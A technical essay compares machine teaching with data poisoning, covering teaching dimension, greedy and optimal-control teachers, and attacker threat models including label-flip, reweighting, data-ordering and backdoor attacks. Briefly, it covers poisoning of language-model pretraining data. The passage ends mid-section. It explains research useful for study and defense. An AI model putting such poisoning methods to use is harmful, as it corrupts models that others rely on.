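# Teaching a Learner Through Chosen Training Examples, Compared With Data Poisoning

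## Learners, teachers and attackers

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training examples so that a given learning algorithm produces a particular model. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. Work on machine teaching has mostly assumed a helpful teacher, often with a human student, while poisoning is a topic in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case of poisoning to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Both fields start from the observation that a learning algorithm is a fixed procedure, so anyone who controls its training data and can work out what the procedure will do with them has some control over the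 resulting model.

### From examples to a model

In supervised learning, the setting of most of this research, a training set is a collection of pairs (x, y). The input x might be the word counts of an email, and the label y its classification as spam or not spam. A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. A loss function ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label, and training is a search for parameters that make the total loss small.

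The learner is the procedure that carries out this search. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) represents it as a map A from a training set D to a model A(D). The model depends on the map as well as the data. One learner in the paper fits a line through the origin, y = θx, with a penalty of weight λ on steep slopes. From a single example (x, y), it produces θ = xy/(x² + λ). For the example (1, 2), the slope is 1 when λ = 1 and 2/3 when λ = 2.

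Neural networks have no such closed formula. They reach their parameters through many small steps, usually by some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose update rule is

w ← w − η∇ℓ

Here w stands for the parameters, ∇ℓ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss on the current example rises fastest), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a model that predicts wx, with loss ½(wx − y)² and therefore gradient (wx − y)x. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the example (2, 6) gives

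w ← 0 − 0.1 × (0 − 6) × 2 = 1.2

A slope of 3 would fit this example exactly, so one step covers 40 percent of the distance. In practice the learner averages the gradient over a small group of examples, a mini-batch, before each step. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the result of training as M(D), where M includes the starting parameters, the step sizes and the order of the examples.

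The order of the training examples can change the result for a sequential learner but not for a batch learner, which fits the whole set at once. If the toy training set also contains (1, 1), ordinary least squares returns a slope of 13/5, or 2.6, in either order. SGD is a sequential learner, even when it works in mini-batches. One pass over the same two examples ends at a slope of 1.18 if it starts with (2, 6) and 1.26 if it starts with (1, 1).

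*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) shows where such a gap comes from. To a first approximation, a pass over the data moves the parameters by the sum of all the gradients at the starting point, which is the same in any order and takes the toy learner to 1.3. The next term, of size η², depends on which examples came earlier. It subtracts 0.12 in the first ordering and 0.04 in the second. With smaller steps and more passes, the toy learner would approach 2.6 in either ordering. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped like the toy learner's, so two orderings may lead the network to different places.

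### What a teacher or an attacker may change

A teacher and an attacker both influence the learner only through its data. They differ in where they usually start and how freely they can act.

| | Machine teaching | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The learner arrives at a target model | The trained model serves the attacker |
| Starting point | A blank page, or a pool of candidate examples | A training set that somebody else collected |
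| Permitted changes | Compose the whole teaching set, and for sequential learners its order | Some of: add, alter, delete, reweight, reorder |
| How much | As many examples as it takes, though fewer is better | A poisoning budget: a number or share of examples |
| Knowledge | Usually the full workings of the learner | Anything from full knowledge to almost none |

Teachers work under restrictions too. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who may invent any input but must label it as the target model would, from a lying teacher, who may give any input any label. In pool-based teaching, the teacher can only pick examples from an existing collection, because artificial ones can look like nonsense to a human student.

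The attacker's best-studied operations are adding and altering training examples. Altering only the labels is called a label-flip attack, and altering only the inputs is called a clean-label attack. It is natural to assume a clean-label attack when the victim has experts or software do the labeling. Sosnin and colleagues limit the attacker to altering at most n examples, changing each feature by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ν to zero gives the clean-label case.

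*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes both deletion and repetition by giving every genuine observation a whole-number weight. A weight of 0 removes the observation, 1 leaves it unchanged and k makes it appear k times. The attacker's budget B caps the total distance of the weights from 1, so dropping three observations and tripling a fourth uses 3 + 2 = 5 of the budget. A second limit caps the number of copies of any one observation.

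Reordering changes even less, since every example stays in the set unaltered and appears the same number of times. In Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker works from inside the storage system or the software that feeds data to the learner. When this attacker reordered whole batches, the test accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, fell from 90.5 percent to between 78 and 80 percent. The same reordering barely affected a classifier of news texts, so its effect varies a good deal across learners and datasets.

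The official terminology, from Vassilev and colleagues, defines control over training data as inserting or modifying samples, which doesn't clearly cover deleting, reweighting or reordering them. Their separate category for control over source code mentions the random number generator, which someone could presumably tamper with to reorder the data.

The phrase "reweighting attack" has no settled use either. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a "reweighting factor" to make already poisoned items count for more. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), the adversary corrupts scores that someone else uses to compute training weights. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses reweighting as a defense. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes a similar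 idea under another name, but its deceiver picks a misleading sample to show an auditor, and no learner trains on it. Here a reweighting attack means changing how much genuine examples count in training, by selecting, repeating, dropping or weighting them, without altering their content. The attack of Carreau and colleagues fits this definition, though they do not use the name. The pool-based teacher does much the same thing, but to help the learner.

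The cutoff for a small budget is partly a convention. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, classes budgets of up to 10 percent of the training set as small and up to 30 percent as medium. But Sosnin and colleagues cite work in which tampering with less than 1 percent of the examples severely damaged a model's predictions.

### Knowledge is not power over the data

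An attacker's power is the set of operations they can perform and the number of examples they can perform them on. Their knowledge is what they can find out about the learner and its data before acting. The literature often conflates the two. For instance, the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts poisoning attacks by goal, label visibility, attacker knowledge and training paradigm, and discusses the attacker's "access level" under knowledge. The word "strong" is also applied to opposite levels of knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues describe assumptions as very strong when the attacker knows everything, while Shumailov and colleagues claim one of the strongest threat models in the literature, explaining that their black-box attacker starts out knowing nothing about the model or the data.

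In actual threat models, an attacker's knowledge and power can vary independently. The attacker in Sosnin and colleagues knows the architecture, the starting parameters, the data order and every training example, but can change only n examples within fixed limits. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same power. The guarantee applies to only one random seed, since the starting parameters and data order must stay fixed. The black-box attacker in Shumailov and colleagues is nearly the reverse, because it cannot see the model but can manipulate every batch that reaches it. This attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in model, on the same batches and uses the surrogate's losses to estimate those of the real model.

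Other attackers know little about the learner and have little control over its training data. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the adversary can only add points and does not know the model's parameters or the actual training examples, but does have a separate sample from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a comparable model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes a weaker adversary, an ordinary web user who publishes text in the hope that a future language model will train on it. This person cannot decide which pages the model's developer collects or keeps, so the text may never enter the training data.

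Cinà and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, of the model, and of the test inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The usual term "white-box" covers knowledge of both the learner and the training data, which makes it hard to ask which of the two the attacker needs to know. It is clearer to keep "white-box" and "black-box" for knowledge of the learner, and to call an attacker data-aware if they see the actual training set before acting, or data-oblivious if they know only the distribution it was drawn from.

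### What attackers want

An attacker's least targeted goal is a model that makes more mistakes on everything. Cinà and colleagues call such attacks indiscriminate, and Vassilev and colleagues call them availability attacks because the system becomes useless to the people who rely on it.

An attacker may instead want only one or a few wrong predictions. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business that plants fake likes and shares on a social network so that the recommendation system favors its content for certain users. The business is not trying to spoil anyone else's recommendations. In a backdoor attack, the model makes the attacker's intended errors only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker therefore needs some control over the inputs after training as well as over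 the training data.

The last goal is a chosen model, where the attacker specifies the exact parameters that the learner should reach. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) studies attackers of this kind, as does *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), in which one fictitious attacker wants a wine classifier to behave as though only alcohol content were related to quality. Many different sets of parameters could produce general damage, a single error or a backdoor, but an attacker with a chosen model in mind wants one particular set. A chosen model is also the teacher's usual goal, which is one reason teaching and poisoning look most alike in this case.

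### Two views of the relation

Mei and Zhu see "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker", and Zhu and colleagues call the poisoning problem a special case of machine teaching. *Machine Teaching*, the research web page of Zhu's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defines the subject as "the control of machine learning" and lists poisoning among its uses in security. On this view, a teacher who wants a good model and an attacker who wants a harmful one solve the same optimization problem, a search over training sets with the learner's own search nested inside it.

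The opposing view starts from the attacker's budget. Unlike a teacher who composes the whole training set, an attacker who controls one example in a hundred has to contend with the other ninety-nine, which the learner also fits. This view therefore focuses on which models are reachable, meaning that some set of poison examples within the budget could make the learner settle on them. A defender of the first view can answer that a budget is one more constraint in the same problem, and Zhu and colleagues do allow for one. The two sides disagree about whether this constraint only makes the attacker's task harder or makes it a different kind of task, with its own theory.

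The views differ on several questions that evidence can settle, at least for particular learners. An honest teacher steers a learner using only correctly labeled examples, but it is less clear whether an attacker who controls only a little of the training data can do harm that way. The standard teacher also knows the learner completely. If poisoning is the same thing as teaching, an attacker without that knowledge should be much less effective. The same may be true of an attacker who never sees the training set and so cannot predict how the rest of the data will affect the learner. It is harder to predict whether knowing the learner makes an attack easier or harder to detect. A well-informed attacker can succeed with fewer or smaller changes, but examples tuned closely to one learner may stand out from the genuine ones.

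## What a teacher who knows the update rule can achieve

Learning a threshold on a line is the standard illustration of how far a teacher can reduce the number of training examples needed. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative below a threshold θ* and positive from θ* upward. The learner may place its own threshold anywhere between its largest negative example and its smallest positive one. Zhu and colleagues compare how many examples it takes to bring this learner within 0.001 of θ*. With n random examples, neighboring inputs lie about 1/n apart, so narrowing the gap around θ* to 0.001 takes about 1,000. An active learner, which picks inputs and asks for their labels, can halve the remaining interval with each query by choosing its midpoint, so it needs about 10 queries (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A teacher who knows θ* needs two examples, a negative just below the threshold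 and a positive just above it, no more than 0.001 apart.

Two examples would still suffice for an error of one millionth, while the active learner would need 20 queries and the passive learner about a million examples. The teacher needs fewer examples only because of what it already knows. Its task is to convey θ* to a learner that accepts only examples.

### How few examples can suffice

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of count into a general measure. They start from a class C of concepts, where a concept is a rule that labels every possible input positive or negative. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of labeled examples that fits c and no other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of examples that its hardest concept requires:

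TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

A teacher can identify a rectangle on a large grid, with sides parallel to the axes, using six examples. Two positive examples at opposite corners ensure that any rectangle that fits the examples contains the target. Four negative examples, one just outside each side, prevent it from being larger. For boxes in d dimensions, the same construction uses 2 + 2d examples.

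Other classes are much harder to teach. Suppose one concept labels every input positive and, for each input, another concept labels only that input negative. To teach the all-positive concept, the teacher has to show every input, because any input left out might be the negative one. The teaching dimension is therefore one less than the number of concepts. Each of the other concepts takes only one example, its negative input, so removing the all-positive concept reduces the teaching dimension to 1.

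The VC dimension is the usual guide to how many random examples a learner needs. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the concepts in a class can label in every possible way. The hard-to-teach class above has a VC dimension of only 1. Goldman and Kearns also construct a class of n concepts with a teaching dimension of 1 and a VC dimension of log₂ n, so neither quantity bounds the other. Part of the mismatch arises because the VC dimension concerns learning a concept approximately, while the teaching dimension requires the learner to identify it exactly.

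The classic definition also requires the examples to work for every learner that fits its data. If a threshold on a line can be any real number, no finite set of examples rules out all thresholds but one, so the teaching dimension is infinite. However, a support vector machine (SVM) always puts its boundary midway between the closest examples of opposite label, so two examples at equal distances on either side of the target threshold θ* teach it exactly. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) therefore defines the teaching dimension of a model relative to one learner, as the size of the smallest training set from which that learner produces the target and nothing else.

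"The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners" gives the minimum number of examples needed to teach several linear learners that penalize large parameters with strength λ. An SVM whose boundary passes through the origin needs λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up, to learn the exact parameters θ*, because the penalty pulls the parameters toward zero and each example can offset only a limited amount of that pull. With λ = 1 and a target of length 3, the teacher needs nine examples. If only the boundary's position matters, one example is enough, because any positive multiple of θ* gives the same boundary.

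Ridge regression, the penalized line-fitting learner from the previous section, can be taught an exact slope with one example, but even a well-meaning teacher has to give that example a false label. For a target slope θ*, Zhu and colleagues give the label at input x as θ*x + λθ*/x, where the second term moves the label off the target line by just enough to cancel the penalty. This is why (1, 2) gave a slope of 1 when λ was 1. The correctly labeled example (1, 1) would give that learner a slope of ½. A teacher who uses a correct label can get close to the target by choosing a large input, since (10, 10) gives a slope of 100/101.

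Work on teaching sets now extends to models that generate text. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) treat a language as an infinite set of strings. They study an abstract learner that sees strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones from the same language. A teaching set is a finite group of strings that guarantees success once they have all appeared, whatever else the learner sees. Earlier work found that one string per language is always enough if the learner only has to generate correctly from some point onward. Mansouri and colleagues prove that the sets may have to be arbitrarily larger if the learner's output must also stop changing, and larger again if the learner must be able to certify that its output is valid.

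### One step at a time

None of these counts involve an update rule or depend on the order of the examples. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a learner that runs stochastic gradient descent and a teacher who supplies one example per step. The omniscient teacher knows the learner's features, loss function, learning rate, current parameters w and target parameters w*. The paper also describes teachers with less information, a case that matters more for attackers.

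The teacher's method follows from expanding a square. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the chosen example, so that the step takes the learner to w′ = w − ηg. The squared distance to the target is then

‖w′ − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The first term on the right is the distance before the step, which the teacher cannot change. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example. With squared loss and inputs of length 1, it is the square of the learner's prediction error on that example, and with logistic regression it is the square of the probability that the learner gives to the wrong label. The difficulty depends on where the learner is now and not on where the teacher wants it to go. The inner product is the usefulness of the example, which is large when the step points from w toward w*.

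At each step the omniscient teacher picks the example that minimizes

η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

This quantity is the change in squared distance, so the best example is the one that brings the learner nearest to the target in a single step. The method is greedy because it ignores all later steps.

The one-dimensional learner from the previous section shows why difficulty counts against an example. It starts at w = 0 with η = 0.1, and the target is 3. The example (2, 6) has a difficulty of 144 and a usefulness of 36, so the squared distance changes by 1.44 − 7.2 = −5.76, from 9 to 3.24, which leaves the learner 1.8 short of the target. The example (4, 12) also lies on the target line and is four times as useful, at 144. But its difficulty is 2,304, so the learner overshoots the target by 1.8 and the squared distance changes by the same amount, 23.04 − 28.8 = −5.76.

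Liu and colleagues infer a typical order of teaching from the two terms. Gradients are usually large at the start, so avoiding difficult examples matters most then. Near the target the gradients are small, the η² term shrinks, and the teacher can use harder, more useful examples. This resembles curriculum learning, a training strategy that moves from easy examples to hard ones, but here the order follows from the formula, so nobody has to specify it.

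Picking the best example at every step doesn't automatically beat picking examples at random. A greedy step might bring the learner closer to the target but leave it somewhere that the available examples can do little more. Liu and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. They define the teaching volume TV(w) as the largest reduction in squared distance that any single example can achieve from w. The condition is that whenever w₁ is at least as close to the target as w₂,

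‖w₁ − w*‖² − TV(w₁) ≤ ‖w₂ − w*‖² − TV(w₂)

The condition means that if one learner is closer to the target than another, it is still at least as close after each takes its best possible step. When both learners have the same start and learning rate, the taught learner is no farther from the target than the randomly fed one after the first step, and the condition extends this to every later step. The omniscient teacher is therefore never slower than random examples. Squared loss meets the condition when the teacher may use any input up to a fixed length. Other losses and datasets would need their own check, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

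A second theorem gives the speed. Suppose the teacher can invent any input up to length R. The teacher can then choose an input that lies along the gap itself, x = γ(w − w*), for some scale factor γ. The gradient on a linear model is a multiple of the input, so the learner moves along the straight line through w and w*. Writing ℓ′ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, the step gives

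w′ − w* = (1 − ηγℓ′)(w − w*)

If the teacher can always keep γℓ′ above zero and at or below 1/η, every step shortens the gap without overshooting. With ν as the smallest value of γℓ′ along the way, each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ην, and the learner comes within ε of the target after

log(‖w⁰ − w*‖/ε) / log(1/(1 − ην))

examples, where w⁰ is the starting point. The count grows as O(log 1/ε), so each extra decimal place of accuracy costs the same number of additional examples. Liu and colleagues prove that squared loss meets the requirement, as do the logistic loss and the SVM's hinge loss if the target has length at most 1. The guarantee is also deterministic. Sample-size bounds for random data hold only with high probability, but this teacher leaves nothing to chance.

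### Twenty-two examples against 240

When the labels contain no noise, random examples can also shrink the error by a constant factor per step, so a logarithmic rate alone doesn't distinguish a teacher from random data. The teacher's advantage is that it shrinks the error by a larger factor. This advantage is easy to calculate for squared loss in 10 dimensions, with η = 0.1 and inputs of length 1.

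Write e for the gap w − w*. An honest label is w*·x, so the learner's prediction error is e·x and the gap after the step is

e′ = e − 0.1(e·x)x

The teacher picks x along e. Then e·x equals the length of e, and e′ = 0.9e. Each example multiplies the squared error by 0.81. Since 0.81²¹ is about 0.012 and 0.81²² is about 0.0097, a 100-fold reduction takes 22 examples. In this setting the greedy teacher is also optimal, because no honest example of length 1 can shorten e by more than a tenth.

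A random input is usually poorly aligned with the error e. The squared error after one step is ‖e‖² − 0.19(e·x)², and in 10 dimensions (e·x)² averages a tenth of ‖e‖². Each random example therefore multiplies the squared error by 1 − 0.019 = 0.981 on average, and a 100-fold reduction takes about 240 examples. The ratio of random examples to chosen examples needed is roughly the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the teacher would still need 22 examples, while random inputs would require about 24,000.

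Now suppose the teacher can lie about labels and the starting distance is 1. The teacher picks the unit-length input u that points from w to w*. The learner moves along u by 0.1 times the difference between the label and its prediction, so this difference must be 10 for the learner to reach w* in one step. The true label is only 1 above the prediction, so the teacher's label must be 9 above the true label. This one example removes the error completely, which 22 honest examples would not do.

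Smaller deliberate label errors help proportionally less. If each label may be off by at most 1 unit, the first step covers 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the teacher can achieve the 100-fold reduction with six examples.

The honest teacher needs 22 examples partly because input length is limited. An honest example of length √10, about 3.2, makes η‖x‖² equal to 1 and takes the learner to the target in one step. In this example, a teacher can therefore reach the target in one step with an extreme input and a true label, or with an ordinary input and an extreme label, but not with an input and a label that are both ordinary.

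### Teaching from a limited pool

A pool-based teacher has to work with the directions that the pool happens to contain, and Liu and colleagues measure how well it covers them with a quantity they call the pool volume. For a pool X it is

V(X) = min over w of max over x in X of ⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖²

where w ranges over the directions that combinations of the pool's examples can produce. If the teacher may stretch or shrink an example to match the length of w, the ratio is the cosine of the angle between them. The pool volume is then the cosine for the worst-served direction, the one whose nearest example is farthest away. A teacher who can invent any input has a volume of 1, and a finite pool usually has a volume between 0 and 1. For a teacher who may rescale the examples, the number needed still grows as O(log 1/ε), subject to a similar limit on overshooting, but the constant in front increases as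 the volume falls.

For the 10-dimensional learner, a restricted pool can raise the number of examples needed about tenfold. Suppose the pool contains only the 10 coordinate directions, at length 1 and with honest labels. If the gap lies along one of them, the teacher needs the same 22 examples as before. If the gap is spread equally over all 10, its cosine with every pool example is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The teacher then has to shrink the gap's 10 coordinates one at a time, and a 100-fold reduction takes 219 examples, hardly better than random inputs.

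Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in a small simulation with a pool of 30 random points. When the data had two dimensions, a teacher who could add and scale pool examples did exactly as well as one who could invent inputs. With 70 dimensions, the teacher limited to the pool did much worse, because combinations of 30 points cannot reach every direction in a 70-dimensional space. A teacher who could rescale the pool examples did better than one who had to use them unchanged.

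Even so, a teacher limited to a random sample can achieve a lower error by choosing a subset than by using the whole sample. Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, return to the threshold on a line, with a learner that puts its threshold halfway between the innermost negative and positive examples. The learner's error is of order 1/n when it trains on all n random examples. If the teacher instead gives it only the pair of oppositely labelled examples whose midpoint is closest to θ*, the error falls to order 1/n². The teacher has on the order of n² pairs to choose from, or about 2,500 with 100 examples.

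The result is similar for a learner that estimates the mean of a bell curve by averaging its data. Averaging all n examples gives an error that shrinks as 1/√n, while the single example nearest to the true mean is typically only about 1/n away. A teacher who picks the best k examples can reduce the error to about n⁻ᵏ, if n is large enough. Ma and colleagues prove their guarantees only for these two simple learners, though they also describe a search algorithm that found good subsets for other regression and classification problems. In both proofs every selected example is genuine, and the teacher improves the estimate only by leaving examples out. An attacker could presumably select examples in the same way for a different target, so harm may not require any false data.

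### Experiments with the omniscient teacher

Liu and colleagues tested their teacher on simulated data and two standard image datasets. Nearly all of the tests used pool-based teaching without rescaling, so the teacher could only choose which genuine example came next. Within each comparison, all methods used the same learning rate.

Logistic regression and SVM learners classified simulated points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in 10 dimensions, with 1,000 points in each. A ridge regression learner received similar data with numerical labels. All three converged much faster with the omniscient teacher than with random examples. Learning was slower when the learner received the teacher's selected examples in random order instead of the teacher's order, so both the choice and the order of examples contributed to the gain.

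On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the learner had to distinguish 0 from 1 or 3 from 5 using 24 random combinations of the pixels. It again converged fastest with the omniscient teacher. This teacher tended to select clearly written digits first and ambiguous ones later, as one might expect from the difficulty and usefulness terms.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the teacher trained only the last layer of a convolutional neural network and left the other layers as ordinary training had set them. The theory assumes a linear model with a convex loss, which describes the last layer of a network with fixed features but not the whole network. The training loss fell fastest under the omniscient teacher, and the taught last layers could reach a higher test accuracy than the original last layer, which ordinary training had produced together with the rest of the network.

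Liu and colleagues also compared the teacher's sequence of examples with a natural one. They trained a classifier to recognize toys, using video from head-mounted cameras worn by four one-year-olds as they played. The classifier learned faster from the teacher's sequence than from random frames. Like the infants' views, the teacher's sequence stayed with one object for long stretches. This similarity is suggestive at most, because it was judged by eye and the video came from only four infants.

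These experiments support the claim that a learner can reach its target in fewer updates, but they don't show that the total work is less. The teacher must know the target in advance and evaluate the candidates in the pool before each update. For CIFAR-10, the researchers obtained the target by first training the network in the usual way. The method makes sense when someone already has the model and wants another learner to acquire it through examples alone. A helpful teacher is sometimes in that position, and so is an attacker who has decided what the victim's model should look like.

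### Where the greedy teacher falls short

The omniscient teacher looks only one step ahead, and Liu and colleagues say it need not be optimal. An exhaustive search for the best sequence is impractical because a pool of n examples allows nᵀ sequences of T steps, which is 10²⁰ sequences for 100 examples and 10 steps.

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, found shorter sequences than the greedy teacher's by treating teaching as a steering problem, in which the learner's parameters are a vehicle's position, each example is a movement of the controls, and the aim is to arrive in the least time. Their learner used squared loss with η = 0.01, and the teacher could choose any input of length up to 1 and any label between −1 and 1. On three teaching tasks, the greedy teacher took 219, 241 and 310 steps, while the control method took 151, 153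 and 259. The difference was much larger when the starting point and the target were far apart. In the most extreme task tested, the greedy teacher needed 10,581 steps and the control method 346.

This happens because the learner moves more easily in some directions than in others. Suppose its parameters are at distance 1 from the origin. A single well-chosen example can move them inward by up to 0.02 or sideways by up to 0.01, but outward by only 0.0025. Moving outward requires an input for which the learner already predicts a positive value, and because labels are capped at 1, the error is small and so is the update. The greedy teacher makes quick progress at first, but it brings the parameters directly between the origin and the target, where all the remaining movement is outward. The control method avoids this slow stretch by taking a route that looks roundabout. Lessard and colleagues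 found that even a simple rule of always moving straight toward the target often beat the greedy teacher, and that it took 2,849 steps in the extreme task.

So 22 examples is the true minimum in the 10-dimensional case only because the limits there fix the length of the input and require honest labels. With other limits, a greedy calculation can greatly understate what a well-informed teacher can do. A weakness of the control method is that it produces a fixed sequence. Small numerical errors accumulate as the learner follows it, and the parameters drift off the planned route unless someone corrects them along the way.

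Finding the smallest teaching set is hard even when the order of examples doesn't matter. Goldman and Kearns prove that it is equivalent to the set cover problem, which is to cover a collection of objects using as few of the available sets as possible. Here the objects are the wrong concepts, and each example covers the ones it rules out. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, but a greedy method that always picks the example ruling out the most remaining concepts comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. We can infer little about particular learners from these worst-case results. For ridge regression and SVMs, Liu and Zhu can write down a smallest teaching set directly.

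All of this assumes a learner that applies its own rule without error. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, instead study learners that sometimes misjudge whether a concept fits an example, as people do, and as language models do when they infer a rule from a few examples in a prompt. If such a learner discards a concept at the first apparent mismatch, it can permanently lose the correct one. A more prudent learner picks the concept that seems to fit the most examples.

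For the prudent learner, the smallest teaching set is no longer the best one. Telle and colleagues give a case with two concepts and two examples, where either example alone would be enough for an error-free learner. If the learner misjudges the first example 10 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, teaching succeeds with probability 0.81 using the first alone, 0.64 using the second alone, and 0.89 using both. Extra examples never reduce the prudent learner's chance of success as long as the error rates are below one half and do not depend on the concept.

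They also tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 among the numbers up to 1,000. They first measured how often the model misjudged whether each number was divisible by each of the five. Then they showed it a number with exactly one of these divisors and asked which one it had. When the model had rarely misjudged a number, it named the wrong divisor less than 10 percent of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored the model's error rates could have picked numbers on which it failed more than half the time. With teaching sets of two numbers, errors in judging divisibility were less closely related to errors in naming the divisor.

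The task is artificial, and Telle and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes. They also taught the model through a prompt rather than through training, so its parameters did not change. Still, the experiment illustrates that the omniscient teacher's formula accounts for the rule a learner is supposed to follow, but not for how reliably the learner follows it.

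### Learners that know they are being taught

A gradient learner treats its training data as if nobody had selected them, whereas a human student usually knows that the teacher chose the examples. If a teacher introduces a new word by pointing at three very different dogs, the student can assume that the variety was deliberate.

Bayesian teaching is a model of how such examples come about. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, state the rule as follows. A teacher who wants to convey a hypothesis h picks the data d with probability

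P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The more strongly a dataset would lead the learner to the target concept h, the more likely the teacher is to pick it. The exponent α sets how strictly the teacher optimizes. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the teacher settles on the most convincing data. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching "even numbers" with {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. Both sets fit the concept and are equally likely as random draws, but only the second steers the learner away from "the number 2".

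A smaller case shows what a learner gains by knowing that a teacher chose its example. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 10 and the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, "even numbers" and "multiples of four". If it sees the number 4 and assumes a random draw, it gives "multiples of four" a probability of 71 percent, because the chance of drawing 4 is 1 in 2 from the multiples of four and 1 in 5 from the even numbers. But a Bayesian teacher of "even numbers" with α = 1 would choose 4 in only 8 percent of cases. In 84 percent of cases it would choose 2, 6 or 10, because they exclude the other hypothesis. A learner that knows how the teacher chooses would therefore give "multiples of four" a probability of 86 percent after seeing the same 4.

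People seem to teach this way. In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show an observer where it was. Those showing the goal more often took routes that made it obvious early on. In another experiment, participants who were demonstrating which colored tiles were safe made otherwise unnecessary detours over the safe ones. A standard algorithm for inferring goals from behavior learned more from these demonstrations than from efficient ones, although it was not designed to account for teaching. Well-chosen examples therefore help even when the learner doesn't know it is being taught, and can help more if it does.

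An aware learner can also correct for a teacher's mistaken beliefs about it. Zhu and colleagues describe a ridge regression learner with λ = 2 whose teacher believes that λ is 1. The teacher sends (1, 2) to convey a slope of 1, but this learner would estimate a slope of 2/3. If the learner knows what the teacher believes, it can work out the intended slope and replace the example with (1, 3), which gives a slope of 1.

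If the teacher and learner agree on too much in advance, teaching becomes a code. For example, they can number the concepts and the inputs, and the teacher can then convey the 50th concept by showing the 50th input, whatever its label. Every concept then takes one example, and the teaching dimension no longer measures anything about the concepts. Goldman and Kearns rule this out by requiring a teaching sequence to work for any learner that fits the data, including one that has no arrangement with the teacher. Later definitions allow some shared expectations. In preference-based teaching, both sides rank the concepts in the same order, and the examples only have to exclude those that rank above the target. This takes fewer examples than the classic definition, but according to Zhu and colleagues, there is no generally accepted line between legitimate expectations and collusion.

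The omniscient teacher needs no such agreement. A gradient learner responds to every example in a fixed way, so a teacher who knows the update rule can use it as a code. For example, the label 9 units from the truth moves the learner it was designed for exactly to the target, even though the label is false and would mislead a learner with a different step size. Goldman and Kearns's definition would exclude this example because it requires a teaching sequence to fit the target concept, but nothing in the learner prevents the teacher from using it.

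## The view that poisoning is teaching with a harmful target

The omniscient teacher of Liu and colleagues picks whichever example brings the learner closest to a target model, and the calculation is the same whether the target is good or bad. If the target slope were −3 instead of 3, the one-dimensional learner would receive (2, −6) instead of (2, 6) and would approach its target just as fast. On the view that poisoning is a kind of teaching, an attacker differs from a teacher only in the choice of target. Zhu and colleagues call the attacker's victim "the unsuspecting student".

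Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a message. The target model is the message, the training set is the code, and the learner is a decoder that the sender cannot change. The comparison does not depend on the sender's motives, so they define the subject very broadly. They write that "whenever one is optimizing data it is machine teaching", whereas optimizing a model is machine learning.

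Defenders can also use poisoning against attackers. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the defender of a computer-controlled physical system poisons data with calculated disturbances so that an intruder who trains a model on the data gets an inaccurate picture of the system. The disturbances damaged the intruder's model more than random noise of the same average size, although the defender had no access to that model.

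### Turning two levels into one

Mei and Zhu write the attacker's task as one optimization problem inside another:

choose D to minimize R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀), where θ̂ is the model that the learner fits to D

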